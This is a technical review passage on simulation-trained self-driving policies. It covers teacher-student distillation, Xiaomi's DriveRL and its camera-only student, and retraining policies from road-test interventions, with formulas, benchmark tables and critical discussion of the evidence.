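A privileged teacher is a policy that receives exact simulator state and trains a student policy that receives only sensor data. This transfer of behaviour is called distillation. Distillation suits driving because a policy with object-level inputs is small enough to run for billions of steps, unlike a large image network.

The student could simply imitate recordings of the teacher, but its errors would then compound, as they do when a policy imitates human drivers. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, avoids this by letting the student drive during training. At every state the student reaches, the teacher supplies the decision it would have made there. The student's parameters θ are chosen to minimise

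E_{S ~ d_student} [ L(π_student(O_student(S)), π_teacher(O_teacher(S))) ]

where S is a simulator state and d_student is the range of states that the student's own driving leads to. The functions O turn a state into what each policy observes, an image for the student and a list of objects for the teacher. L measures how far apart their decisions are, and E is the average. If the student drifts half a metre towards the kerb, for example, the teacher's answer is a path back to the lane.

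### Gigapixel's three stages

In the first stage, the team trained a teacher with its own version of Gigaflow's recipe. The teacher has 2.7 million parameters and drove for 25 billion agent-steps in scenes from 335,000 nuPlan recordings. This took 24 hours on eight GPUs. The teacher's only navigation input is a command to turn left, go straight or turn right, or a marker that the direction is unknown. The student gets the same input, so the teacher can't base its driving on a destination the student doesn't have.

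The student learns in the second stage, from images in which vehicles are cuboids, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Gigapixel produces 50,000 agent-steps per second on one GPU, and its faster drawing method is about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM's photorealistic renderer at the same resolution. The student controls every vehicle, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. The objective becomes

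E_{S ~ d_self-play} E_i [ L(π_student(O_student(S, i)), π_teacher(O_teacher(S, i))) ]

where i is one of the vehicles and d_self-play is the range of states that arise when the student drives them all. Each scene then provides a training example for every vehicle, and the traffic changes as the student improves.

To find the plan the student should have produced in a given state, the software copies the simulator, lets the teacher drive in the copy for four seconds, and uses the path the teacher takes. It discards paths that include a collision or leave the road. At first the teacher also carries out most of the actions, because an untrained student in control of every car would cause chaos. The teacher's share falls to zero over the first 125 million of 150 million steps.

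In a test with a small image network, reinforcement learning needed about 3,000 times as many driving steps as DAgger to reach the same score.

The third stage uses pairs of images. One is a real photograph from a recording, and the other is Gigapixel's drawing of the same moment, based on the recording's labelled boxes and map. Rowe and colleagues make two copies of the student. A frozen copy receives the drawing, and the other receives the photograph and learns to match it by minimising

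L_plan(π_real, π_sim) + λ‖E_real − E_sim‖²

Here L_plan compares the two plans, and E_real and E_sim are the features that each copy's perception part passes to its planning part. The weight λ is 1. Only the perception part of the second copy changes. This stage used 85,000 pairs for one benchmark and 103,000 for the other, and took about 12 hours on four GPUs.

The system depends on recordings of people driving, although it never uses the human driver's path as a training target. The recordings supply the starting positions, destinations and turn commands for self-play, and the labels for the pairs.

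### Scores by difficulty

Gigapixel's main student uses the architecture of DrivoR, an existing camera planner that proposes 64 paths and selects the one with the highest predicted score. It can therefore be compared directly with DrivoR trained on human trajectories. In both versions, the path scorer learns from recorded scenes to predict a benchmark score.

HUGSIM's driving score, the HD-Score, is

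R × average of [N × D × (5T + 2C) / 7]

where R is the share of the route completed, N and D fall to zero when the car collides or leaves the road, T measures time to collision, and C measures comfort. A car that drives perfectly but stops for good halfway along the route scores 50 out of 100. The table gives the results on 345 scenarios. The last two rows are for a simpler version of the planner that proposes a single path.

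| Policy | Average | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel | 38.5 | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| DrivoR, human trajectories | 35.7 | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| DrivoR, with added simulated data | 38.1 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 |
| Single path, Gigapixel | 33.2 | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 |
| Single path, human trajectories | 20.7 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 |

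Gigapixel's 2.8-point lead over DrivoR equals about ten scenarios going from complete failure to a perfect score. Its lead over the version with added simulated data equals one or two. The single-path planner gained much more, 12.5 points, perhaps because it has no scoring step to reject a bad plan.

Almost all of the main student's gain came from the medium level, and the student did worse than DrivoR on the easy and extreme scenarios. Rowe and colleagues discuss only the extreme ones, in which other vehicles try to hit the car. They found that DrivoR tends to drive fast and so outruns these vehicles, while Gigapixel's student gives way and often gets stuck. Across all scenarios, DrivoR's average collision speed was 5.27 m/s and the student's was 1.95 m/s.

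The extreme level does appear to reward recklessness. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TerraTransfer, reports that a policy that accelerates straight ahead without reacting to anything scores 22.7 there under a modified version of the scoring formula, more than any policy that reacts to traffic. A reward for recklessness doesn't explain why the student still lost 5.9 points in the easy scenarios, where the surrounding traffic is least aggressive.

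On NAVSIM-v2, the newer version of NAVSIM that also tests recovery from shifted positions, Gigapixel scored 50.1 and DrivoR 48.3. Gigapixel did slightly worse from the recorded positions (77.8 compared with 80.9) but better from the shifted ones (63.5 compared with 59.4), as expected from DAgger, which trains the student to recover from its own mistakes. DrivoR with added simulated data scored higher than both overall, at 54.7.

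The team also tested whether more simulated driving helps. On 1,000 held-out scenes in Gigapixel, the single-path student kept improving throughout training, while a student trained by ordinary imitation levelled off after about 100 million steps. The finished policies ranked in the same order after adaptation to real images. On HUGSIM, the full method scored 33.2, a version in which the student drove only one vehicle scored 30.1, and imitation scored 18.6. But the scaling curve comes from tests on drawings, so it doesn't show how much driving from photographs would improve with more simulated training.

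Adaptation depended heavily on the feature-matching term. Without it, the single-path student's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, and letting the planning part change as well reduced the score to 15.8.

### TerraTransfer

TerraTransfer has no drawing stage. Its teacher encodes the road as 64 numbers and the surrounding road users as another 64. A second part of the network turns these numbers into one of 12 actions. The student keeps this second part unchanged and learns to produce the numbers from camera images. Its large pretrained image network, DINOv3, also stays frozen, so training changes only two small adapters on top of it.

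Xiong and colleagues chose this approach over detection software because many different sets of boxes lead to the same 64 numbers, which makes predicting the numbers easier than recovering every box.

Training minimises KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student) + 0.5 L_struct. The first term is the KL divergence from the previous section and makes the student's action probabilities match the teacher's. The second is the structural loss, which compares scenes with one another:

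L_struct = (1/B²) Σ (Sᵢⱼ − Ŝᵢⱼ)²

B is the number of scenes in a batch. Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the student's features for scenes i and j, and Ŝᵢⱼ is the same for the teacher. If the teacher's features for two scenes have a similarity of 0.9 and the student's only 0.2, the pair adds 0.49 to the sum. The team calculates this loss separately for roads and road users, then adds the two. The loss compares only the directions in which the teacher's features vary most, because 9 of the 64 dimensions for roads and 13 of the 64 for road users hold 80% of the variation. Differences in the remaining dimensions are mostly noise that can't be predicted from an image.

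Training the student requires photographs with matching boxes and maps, so that the teacher can process the same moment. Xiong and colleagues used 1.83 million such frames from nuPlan, about 51 hours of driving. This is roughly 18 times as many pairs as Gigapixel used, although consecutive frames are only a tenth of a second apart and very similar. Training took 10 hours on eight GPUs.

TerraTransfer outputs an action instead of a plan, so the team changed the HD-Score to evaluate the path the car drove. Its scores are therefore not comparable with Gigapixel's. On 88 HUGSIM scenarios, the student scored 49.0 and the teacher, driving from exact state, scored 52.0. ECO, the best earlier camera system in the comparison, scored 45.2. On extreme scenarios, ECO led by 25.5 to 15.0.

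The table shows how changes to the training affected the student's score.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.0 |
| Action loss only | 31.9 |
| Structural loss only | 30.7 |
| Structural loss on all 64 dimensions | 44.4 |
| An older image network (ResNet-50) | 45.9 |
| 80% of the frames | 44.5 |
| 60% of the frames | 46.1 |
| Frames from a car that took random actions | 44.5 |

The student trained with the action loss alone matched the teacher's actions more closely than the full method did (a final loss of 0.006 compared with 0.031), yet it drove far worse. How closely a student matches the teacher on individual frames is evidently a poor predictor of how well it drives in closed loop.

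Training on 60% of the frames gave a better result than training on 80%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The 3.8-point lead over ECO is not much larger. The experiment with random actions supports the claim that alignment doesn't need skilled human driving, but its frames came from HUGSIM, so that student had already trained on the test simulator's style of image.

*TerraTransfer++* reports a smaller gap between student and teacher, 54.8 versus 56.2 across 436 scenarios. However, the student's training data included 300,000 images rendered from the test scenes. On the 88 scenarios from the original test, the student scored 63.6 with these images and 57.4 without them. The lower score is the better guide to performance on unfamiliar streets. Updates to the scenes and maps also raised the teacher's score on those 88 scenarios to 64.7. A planning version trained without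 HUGSIM images scored 59.4 on NAVSIM-v2, compared with 50.1 for Gigapixel.

### Whether the gap is only in perception

One experiment in *TerraTransfer++* supports the shared assumption. Xiong and colleagues replaced the teacher's input networks with untrained copies and trained them on exact state, using the same two losses. The resulting policy scored 64.5, almost the same as the teacher, so the alignment method loses very little and most of the drop to 57.4 comes from using camera images. But the simulated traffic and vehicle were the same in every case, so the experiment could not reveal a gap in either.

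#### Missed and unlabelled objects

The frozen planning part was trained only on clean input. When the teacher was given boxes from detection software, it scored 36.1, compared with 57.4 for alignment. Alignment avoids the boxes but doesn't prevent missed objects. If the features omit a cyclist, the planning part receives a description of an empty lane, an error its training didn't prepare it for. Neither paper reports how often this happens.

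*Argus*, a camera policy from Valeo, shows one such weakness. It combines self-play on simple drawings with a version of feature alignment. It left the road in 23 of 441 reconstructed scenes, compared with 3 when the same policy drove from drawings. This tended to happen where the recorded car had passed close to the kerb, which can be hard to see in a photograph but is always clear in a drawing made from a map. Collisions rose much less, from 18 to 23.

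The labels also limit what the camera network can learn. If an unlabeled mattress is lying in the road, Gigapixel's drawing shows a clear road, and adaptation trains the network to treat the photograph as a clear road too. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their drawings leave out debris, weather and lighting, and TerraTransfer lists brake lights and hand signals as omissions. The reconstructed scenes used to align *Argus* had no record of traffic-light states, so its drawings showed every light unlit, and alignment did not train the camera network to distinguish red from green.

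#### Hidden objects

Both teachers can receive the position of a car that the student's cameras can't see. Suppose that in one of ten situations that look identical to the student, a car is about to emerge from behind a van, and the teacher brakes only in that one. The single-path Gigapixel student minimises the absolute distance from the teacher's path, so it does best by predicting the median path, which is to drive on every time. A student trained with KL divergence does best by giving braking a 10% probability. Neither student learns to slow down a little in all ten cases, because the teacher never does.

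Training the first policy on images removes this mismatch. *Pictura* (2026) did so with self-play on rendered camera views, and its policy performed nearly as well as policies with exact state. *Argus* builds on that work and compares a teacher trained on exact state with one trained on drawings. On AlpaSim, the exact-state teacher scored 90.9 and the one trained on drawings scored 88.8. After the same alignment to camera images, the exact-state teacher kept 66% of its score, while the one trained on drawings kept 95%. On HUGSIM, they kept 75% and 97%, respectively.

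This is the best evidence that privileged information causes problems later, although the two policies had different network designs, which may explain part of the difference. Xiong and colleagues say they have not separated the effect of hidden objects from that of other perception errors. In the 345 scenarios that Rowe and colleagues used, *Argus* scored 54.1, compared with 38.5 for Gigapixel and 46.6 for the best version of DriveZero, whose camera model also learned from a self-play teacher.

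#### Different traffic and a different car

A policy with perfect perception can still fail when other drivers behave differently from those in its training. The *Argus* policy that drove from drawings scored 61.1 on AlpaSim after self-play. Further training among recorded traffic raised this to 89.3, mainly because cars from behind hit it in 13 scenes instead of 147. With the final planner, switching from drawings to camera images lowered the score by 4.6 points. Unfamiliar traffic was therefore a much larger problem than perception on this benchmark, but much of the traffic problem was an artefact, because replayed cars don't brake for a slower vehicle. The comparison therefore doesn't show how large the traffic gap would be on a road. The extra training also lowered the policy's HUGSIM score from 75.7 to 71.2, which suggests the policy had partly adapted to one benchmark's traffic.

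Neither Gigapixel nor TerraTransfer has a stage for adapting to the vehicle's response. TerraTransfer's teacher trained with throttle and steering scaled by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't cover a delayed response. Its original student also sends commands directly. In the off-road experiments described earlier, sending commands directly made a real vehicle swing from side to side, and a tracking controller prevented this. Gigapixel's planned paths would work with such a controller. In training, Gigapixel's own controller used settings for nuPlan's car, and the simulated car followed a bicycle model.

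*Argus* retrained its policy with AlpaSim's controller and vehicle model but changed the traffic at the same time, so the benefit of the new vehicle model is unknown. All of these results come from recorded or reconstructed scenes, in which a computer calculates the car's movement. *Argus* describes evaluation on camera data from a deployed vehicle as an open problem.

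## Xiaomi's simulator-trained driver in real traffic

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, has used an object-level policy trained in simulation to drive cars in city traffic. Its Level 3 team presented the policy, DriveRL, in September 2026. DriveRL was trained by reinforcement learning and had already controlled a small fleet of cars. The team published it together with DriveZero, a camera-only student of DriveRL whose results all come from benchmarks. Level 3 cars drive themselves under set conditions while the driver looks away. According to the journalist 何 (2026), in *原小米L3负责人王乃岩创业，攻坚高泛化具身大脑*, this is the first work published under the team's name.

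The developers describe DriveRL's training on nuPlan in detail, but they devote only a paragraph to the road.

### Turning driving logs into interactive scenes

Each training simulation starts from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. The recording supplies the map, the traffic lights and two seconds of every road user's movement. DriveRL then takes over the car that recorded the scene and drives it for up to 110 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 22 seconds.

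Nothing in the training compares DriveRL's actions with the human driver's. The human's route matters only as a source of destinations. The simulator picks one or two positions that the recorded car reached later and gives them to the policy as goals. Half the time it moves a goal to the centre of a nearby lane, which it chooses with weight

(1 − d/20)²

where d is the lane's distance from the original goal in metres. A lane 4 metres away has a weight of 0.64, compared with 1 for a lane at the goal itself, so the policy sometimes has to reach a lane that the human didn't use. Human driving therefore influences where each scene starts and roughly where the car is going, but not how it steers or brakes on the way.

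DriveRL receives the recent movement of up to 95 other road users within 200 metres, while Gigaflow's policy receives the current state of 20. DriveRL controls how quickly the car's acceleration and steering angle change. The car follows a bicycle model, but its response lags the command, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds for acceleration and 0.05 seconds for steering. After 0.2 seconds, the car has made about 63% of a requested change in acceleration. Gigaflow's vehicle model has no such delay, and delay often caused problems on the real vehicles in earlier sections.

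The team ran 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 GPUs. In about 21 hours, DriveRL took roughly 52 billion steps, equivalent to 330 years of driving. Gigaflow's policy trained on almost 30 times as much driving, but that total includes every vehicle in each world, while DriveRL's includes only one per world.

### Replayed cars, IDM cars and sudden braking

Other road users repeat their recorded movements in half of the worlds, while IDM controls the vehicles in the other half. The two kinds of traffic offset each other's weaknesses, since replayed cars never react and IDM cars give way too easily.

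Once DriveRL has left the human's path, a recorded vehicle may be due to enter the scene where the policy's car now is, so the simulator runs a check before inserting each recorded vehicle. Without this check, DriveRL would lose reward for collisions it could not have prevented, like those in Waymax where a vehicle appeared inside the tested car.

The logs contain few emergency stops, so the simulator adds some. It marks each vehicle ahead of the policy's car as a candidate with 3% probability. At every step, a candidate has a 5% chance of braking to a standstill at up to 10 m/s². A candidate brakes after an average of 20 steps, or 4 seconds, and has a 99.6% chance of braking at some point in a full run.

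The simulator can also let copies of the policy drive other vehicles. The version of DriveRL that produced the main benchmark scores and taught the camera student did not use this option.

### A reward that multiplies

The reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

where h is the penalty for a serious failure, d is 1 if that failure ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of a goal. A new collision costs 1. Leaving the road ends the run and costs a base amount of 2, adjusted for speed. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, score lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

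Because these scores are multiplied, the policy can't make up for one bad score with five good ones. If five are perfect and time to collision scores 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas an average would be 0.87. Dividing by 110 means a perfect run receives a total of 1 from this term before discounting, the same size as the penalty for one collision.

DriveRL observes traffic lights, but its reward has no penalty for running a red one. In a separate, smaller experiment, the team measured how often the policy ran a red light in scenes where the human driver had obeyed it. Adding a penalty reduced the rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but lowered the nuPlan score by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six tests. The score ignores red lights, so a team that chose its policy by nuPlan score alone would choose the one that runs more of them. In its account of the road tests, Xiaomi does not say whether the deployed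 version had the penalty.

### A short search before each action

DriveRL's network does not output a single command. For acceleration and steering it gives two numbers, α and β, that define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how strongly the policy favours each value between 0 and 1. In training, the policy draws actions at random from this curve. In tests it takes the peak, at

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

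With α = 3 and β = 2, the peak is at 2/3. The simulator maps the range from 0 to 1 onto changes in acceleration from −8 to 5 m/s³, so this command is about 0.67 m/s³.

An optional search checks whether another action would be better than the policy's choice. It simulates up to 64 candidates that are plausible under the policy, each for five steps, or one second at the training rate. The critic, the network that predicts future reward, helps estimate each candidate's value. The search replaces the policy's choice only if a candidate's estimated value is better by at least 0.03, because errors in the critic could otherwise make the car switch between actions needlessly. On the scale of the training reward, 0.03 equals the reward for just over three steps of perfect driving, so a slightly smoother ride would rarely justify a switch, but avoiding a collision easily would.

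The search needs no further training. It raised the mean nuPlan score by 0.11 points with 8 candidates and by 0.56 with 64. Nearly all of the 64-candidate gain came from replayed traffic, where the score rose by 0.99 points on average, against 0.12 in IDM traffic. Replayed cars never make room, so a poor choice by the policy is more likely to end in a collision, and the search has more to correct.

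### Benchmark scores with and without self-play

The team tested on three public sets of nuPlan scenes, Val14 (1,118 scenes), Test14-hard (272) and Test14-random (261), and ran each with both kinds of traffic. The table also includes the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and the best of four self-play versions.

| Scenes | Other vehicles | DriveRL | DriveRL with search | Best self-play version | PDM-Closed |
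|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Log replay | 95.16 | 95.54 | 95.09 | 92.84 |
| Val14 | IDM | 94.25 | 94.53 | 93.92 | 92.12 |
| Test14-hard | Log replay | 89.97 | 91.13 | 90.04 | 65.08 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.18 | 89.15 | 88.96 | 75.19 |
| Test14-random | Log replay | 94.50 | 95.93 | 95.04 | 90.05 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 95.00 | 95.12 | 95.63 | 91.63 |
| Mean | | 93.01 | 93.57 | 93.11 | 84.49 |

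On Val14 with IDM traffic, DriveRL is level with TerraZero (94.19) and Gigaflow (93.8). It stands out more on the hard scenes, where the best planners that learned from human driving scored about 77. DriveRL beat them by 12 points, which is equivalent to about 33 scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score. DriveRL also outscored a replay of the human driver's route in all six tests.

However, these tests suit DriveRL unusually well. It trained in nuPlan's cities with equal parts replayed and IDM traffic, the same two kinds the benchmark uses. Gigaflow's policy, by contrast, had never driven on nuPlan's roads before it was tested.

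Self-play made no consistent difference. The self-play version in the table drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles as well as its own car. Its mean score was 0.10 points higher than DriveRL's, but it did worse in three of the six tests. The team reports the best checkpoint (saved stage of training) from each run, and that selection alone would produce differences of this size. The training runs also differed, with the self-play versions using a quarter as many worlds and twice as many updates.

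The other three self-play versions, which added augmentation, disturbances or both, averaged between 92.24 and 92.40. The disturbances removed parts of other vehicles' movement history, made the policy's own car respond less predictably and triggered sudden braking. Real perception and actuators produce disturbances like these all the time. A policy trained with them could drive better on a real road and still score lower on nuPlan, where the car responds predictably and the object data is clean.

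### The camera-only student

DriveZero learns to plan four seconds of driving from four camera images. For each recorded scene, the trained DriveRL policy continues driving from the recorded moment, and the student learns to predict the path the policy takes. Unlike Gigapixel's student, DriveZero's never drives in a simulator during training.

A small version of the student scored slightly lower on the original NAVSIM benchmark when trained on DriveRL's paths (93.61) than when trained on human paths (93.92). DriveRL can also generate paths to destinations the human driver never went to, and adding these raised the score to 94.41. The largest student, trained with extra simulated scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, 57.1 on NAVSIM-v2 and 46.6 on HUGSIM. TerraTransfer++ has since scored higher on NAVSIM-v2, and Argus has scored higher on HUGSIM.

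None of this is evidence about the cars in traffic, because DriveRL drove them from lists of objects.

### What changed for the road

The team used self-play for the road version even though it had not helped on nuPlan. They reasoned that the benchmark does not reward natural interaction with its IDM traffic. IDM cars don't hesitate, wave anyone through or speed up to close a gap, so a policy that judges other drivers well earns few extra points.

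This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that self-play teaches a policy to interact well with people. Copies of a policy can still learn conventions that human drivers don't share. Mixing in replayed and IDM vehicles, as the nuPlan self-play versions did, should make those conventions less rewarding. Xiaomi has not published a direct test, which would compare versions trained with and without self-play on the same streets.

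An acquaintance of Naiyan Wang, one of DriveZero's four project leads, told 何 that Wang believes a policy that practises against itself under varied conditions, with only a few basic rules in its reward, tolerates errors far better than one that imitates people. The benchmark results support part of this view, since DriveRL beat the imitation-based planners most clearly on the hardest scenes, but it did so without self-play.

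Three other changes separate the road version from the one on nuPlan:

- Its training scenes and goals come from Xiaomi's own driving logs. As before, the policy does not imitate the human drivers in them.
- Most training input consists of objects that software has labelled automatically in the recordings. The team mixes in what the cars' own perception software reported at the time, including its mistakes.
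- The team applied what it calls extensive domain randomization, though it gives no ranges.

The recorded perception errors are the most valuable addition because they train the policy on missed objects, which the Tartu policy's training lacked. They are also more realistic than independent random noise, which shifts every object slightly at every step. A real detector may lose a cyclist for a second behind a row of parked cars.

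In an interactive scene, the recorded perception errors are still only valid for the recorded car's position. If DriveRL stops 20 metres further back, different objects would be hidden from its cameras, but the recording only shows what the perception software missed from the original position. The team has not published how often it used the degraded input or how much that input helped.

On the vehicle, DriveRL depends on three other programs: one detects objects, one maps the surrounding lanes as the car drives, and a navigation program supplies goals. On nuPlan, DriveRL normally receives two goals, one twice as far away as the other (60 and 120 metres at a speed of 10 m/s). With only the distant goal, its mean score fell from 93.01 to 91.46. A late or misplaced goal could therefore make the car drive worse even if it detected every vehicle correctly.

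### The published road evidence

Xiaomi's developers say they deployed DriveRL on a small fleet and validated it in real traffic. They describe one demonstration, in which DriveRL controlled the car in closed loop on a crowded urban road. Their project page has a video of it.

| Information about the road tests | What Xiaomi has published |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | "A small fleet", without a number |
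| Conditions | A crowded urban road with dense traffic |
| Visual record | A demonstration video |
| Distance or hours driven | None |
| Interventions by safety drivers | None |
| Collisions or near misses | None |
| Comparison with another policy | None |
| Simulator scores for the road version | None |

The demonstration shows the kind of transfer to the physical world that Gigaflow's developers said was still missing. DriveRL used a car's own perception and drove among people rather than copies of itself. None of the other self-play systems in the earlier sections has been reported to do this. The off-road vehicles in *MILER* also used real perception, but they drove without traffic.

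A video cannot show how often this works, because the developers chose which drive to publish and a policy that needs help every kilometre could still produce several good minutes. It is also unclear from the account whether a rule-based safety layer could override DriveRL or whether the run-time search was active, so other software may account for some of the good driving. The sim-to-real gap can't be calculated because there are no road figures, and the nuPlan scores are for a policy with different logs, different traffic and cleaner input.

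### The Nürburgring lap and Xiaomi's production cars

Xiaomi's Level 3 team is better known for a racetrack test. On 22 June 2026, a driverless Xiaomi YU7 GT completed the 20.8 km Nordschleife circuit at the Nürburgring in Germany in 10 minutes and 29 seconds. 虎嗅's *雷军招来的90后AI天才王乃岩、陈龙相继离开小米，投身物理AI创业* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, presents the lap as an example of the same approach to learning as DriveZero. But Wang, quoted in the article, describes a more conventional method, in which one program calculated the theoretically best line and speed and another adjusted the controls many times a second to follow them. 网易's *从赛道自动驾驶搞起，小米准备怎么开发L3？* (2026) likewise describes a system that engineers built from physical models of the car and its tyres. The lap involved extreme vehicle dynamics and no ordinary traffic, so it is not evidence for DriveRL.

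Xiaomi's customer cars do not provide any evidence either, because the company's mainstream models run HAD, a separate driver-assistance system that learned from ten million clips of human driving, according to 虎嗅. Wang left Xiaomi on 7 September to start a robotics company. A person familiar with Xiaomi's driving programme told 虎嗅 that mass production of the Level 3 system was still a long way off.

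## Retraining a policy from its road tests

Xiaomi's developers mixed their cars' perception errors into DriveRL's training data. Some developers go further and use each road test to prepare the next version of the policy. They drive, collect the failures, recreate them in simulation, retrain, check the result and drive again. Researchers have good evidence that this helps the policy handle simulated copies of past failures, but much less evidence that the retrained policy does better on the road.

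### One round of the loop

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole retraining loop for autonomous buses on fixed city routes. The policy first learned by imitating the human drivers in nuPlan, and a safety driver supervises it on the road.

1. The buses drive with the current policy. Software records an intervention when 30 frames of autonomous driving are followed by 20 frames of manual driving.
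2. The team replays each recording in a simulator with the same policy and keeps the cases in which the policy consistently fails. This left 756 cases.
3. Software creates variations of each case. For safe versions, it moves the bus slightly or removes vehicles that don't affect it. For unsafe versions, it may add a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision.
4. The policy trains on the safety drivers' corrections and on the variations. A further term in the objective limits how far it moves from the previous version.
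5. The new policy takes a test on ordinary scenes and past failures. If it passes, the buses receive it. If not, they keep the old one.

In step 4, the network learns to separate safe scenes from unsafe ones by minimising

L = −log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ))]

where s₊ is the similarity between the network's internal summaries of the original case and a safe variation, s₋ is the same for an unsafe variation, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and s₊ is 0.8. If s₋ is 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If the network learns to tell the unsafe scene apart and s₋ falls to −0.2, the loss drops to 0.13.

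### Correcting the simulator, the policy or the scenarios

Developers have to decide what a failure calls for. Replaying it with the same policy helps to narrow down the cause.

| What to correct | Typical sign | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The failure does not recur in simulation | Measured speed errors added to the Spot robot's simulator |
| Policy, reward or controller | The failure recurs, although training covered similar scenes | Limits on cruise-control settings after complaints about comfort on Interstate 24 |
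| Training scenarios | The failure recurs, and training contained nothing like it | Recorded car-park paths, which cut the Simrod's steering error by a third |

The wrong correction can hide a fault in the simulator. Suppose a car stops too late because its brakes respond with a delay that the simulator leaves out. Adding more scenes with braking vehicles won't help, because the policy already handles them in simulation. A larger penalty for small gaps might prevent the failure, but it would also make the car more hesitant everywhere else.

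The buses' replay step is useful for discarding interventions that had nothing to do with the policy, but it also discards real failures that the simulator can't reproduce, even though those failures would show where the simulator is wrong.

### Overfitting to a recorded failure

A policy retrained with log replay can learn to avoid one particular cyclist at one particular moment. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They analysed 2,843 interventions from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 100 cases of each of two common types in CARLA: a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, and an overtaking car cutting in sharply.

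The researchers first looked for when the cause of an intervention began. A model trained on the policy's past experience generated 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the real position had a probability below 0.01%, the road user had done something the policy had rarely encountered. The researchers took the earliest such moment as the start of the cause. If there was none, the software classified the intervention as casual.

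They then retrained the policy in two kinds of scene. In some runs, the cyclist repeated the dangerous movement and then reacted to the car. In others, the cyclist started reacting earlier, so the danger usually didn't arise. The second kind trains the policy not to brake for every cyclist.

Retraining used at most 5% of the cases, and testing used all of them. A run passed if the car neither collided nor got stuck, so the table's figures for stuck cars come from subtracting passes and collisions from the total.

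| Retraining method | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 55% | 45% | 0% | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Reactive scenes, random starting point | 49% | 12% | 39% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Reactive scenes, identified starting point | 82% | 0% | 18% | 81% | 6% | 13% |

The full method did much better than log replay, but some of its safety came from caution, since the car got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases. Retraining produced almost no improvement when the researchers started the simulated scene at the moment of the intervention, because the mistake usually came earlier.

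The software correctly classified 92.5% of 2,400 casual interventions, or 99.7% when it considered only objects within 20 metres. But these were frames of ordinary driving that the researchers treated as interventions. Real drivers may take over for reasons that are harder to classify, such as nervousness when a car overtakes legally but unusually close to them. The researchers also tested the policy only in simulation.

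### Confidence in a learned policy

Retraining on more data can make a policy worse. In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this with a method called DCARL, which keeps the car's existing planner as a baseline. The car collects data as it drives, and the learned policy takes control only where that data gives enough reason to trust it. DCARL does not need long training beforehand.

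An earlier version appeared in Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. That version used the learned policy only when the rule-based planner seemed to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high. According to Zhou and colleagues, it calculated confidence with the Lindeberg–Lévy (central limit) theorem, under which the average of n independent results typically differs from the true value by about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the individual results.

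The 2023 method uses what its developers call the worst confidence value. A simplified calculation shows the principle:

Q_low = Q̄ − kσ/√n

Here Q̄ is the average reward that followed the learned policy's choices in similar situations, and k sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Suppose the baseline planner earns 0.7 on average, the learned policy has averaged 0.8, σ is 0.3 and k is 2. After nine trials, Q_low is 0.6, so the baseline drives. After 100 trials with the same average, Q_low is 0.74 and the learned policy takes over. If poor results later pull Q_low below 0.7, the baseline drives again.

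On a road, no two situations are identical, so a neural network has to estimate these values from similar ones. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) separates two sources of error in these estimates. To measure error from too little data, it uses bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the recordings. If the results differ widely, there is not enough data. To measure error from fitting the network, it compares the outputs of several networks. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) adjusts how cautiously the car drives based on bootstrapped confidence, instead of switching between planners.

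Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, base the handover on predicted danger. They calculate

F = βc + (1 − β)u

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, u is the prediction's uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. If F exceeds a threshold, a human or another program takes over, and the policy later learns from what that expert did. The threshold falls when the model's recent predictions have been poor. For example, with β = 0.5, c = 0.1 and u = 0.5, F is 0.3. That would trigger a handover at a threshold of 0.25 in an unfamiliar place, but not at 0.5 in a familiar one. The physical tests used a mobile robot, so they did not involve a full-size car in traffic.

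### What the improvement guarantee assumes

Cao, Jiang and colleagues define continuous improvement as training that always improves or maintains current performance. They report that DCARL matches or outperforms the default planner at every stage. Any such guarantee depends on the baseline, the data and the reward.

The baseline planner must be able to recover from any situation the learned policy puts the car in. If the policy has already pulled into a gap that is too small, switching to a more careful planner may be too late. The guarantee is also only relative to the baseline, so a policy that matches a poor planner still drives poorly.

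The recordings must resemble the situations the car will meet next. Confidence gained on dry roads may not apply in snow unless the policy's input distinguishes the two. The σ/√n formula also assumes independent results, and 100 recordings from one traffic jam contain much less information than 100 from different days.

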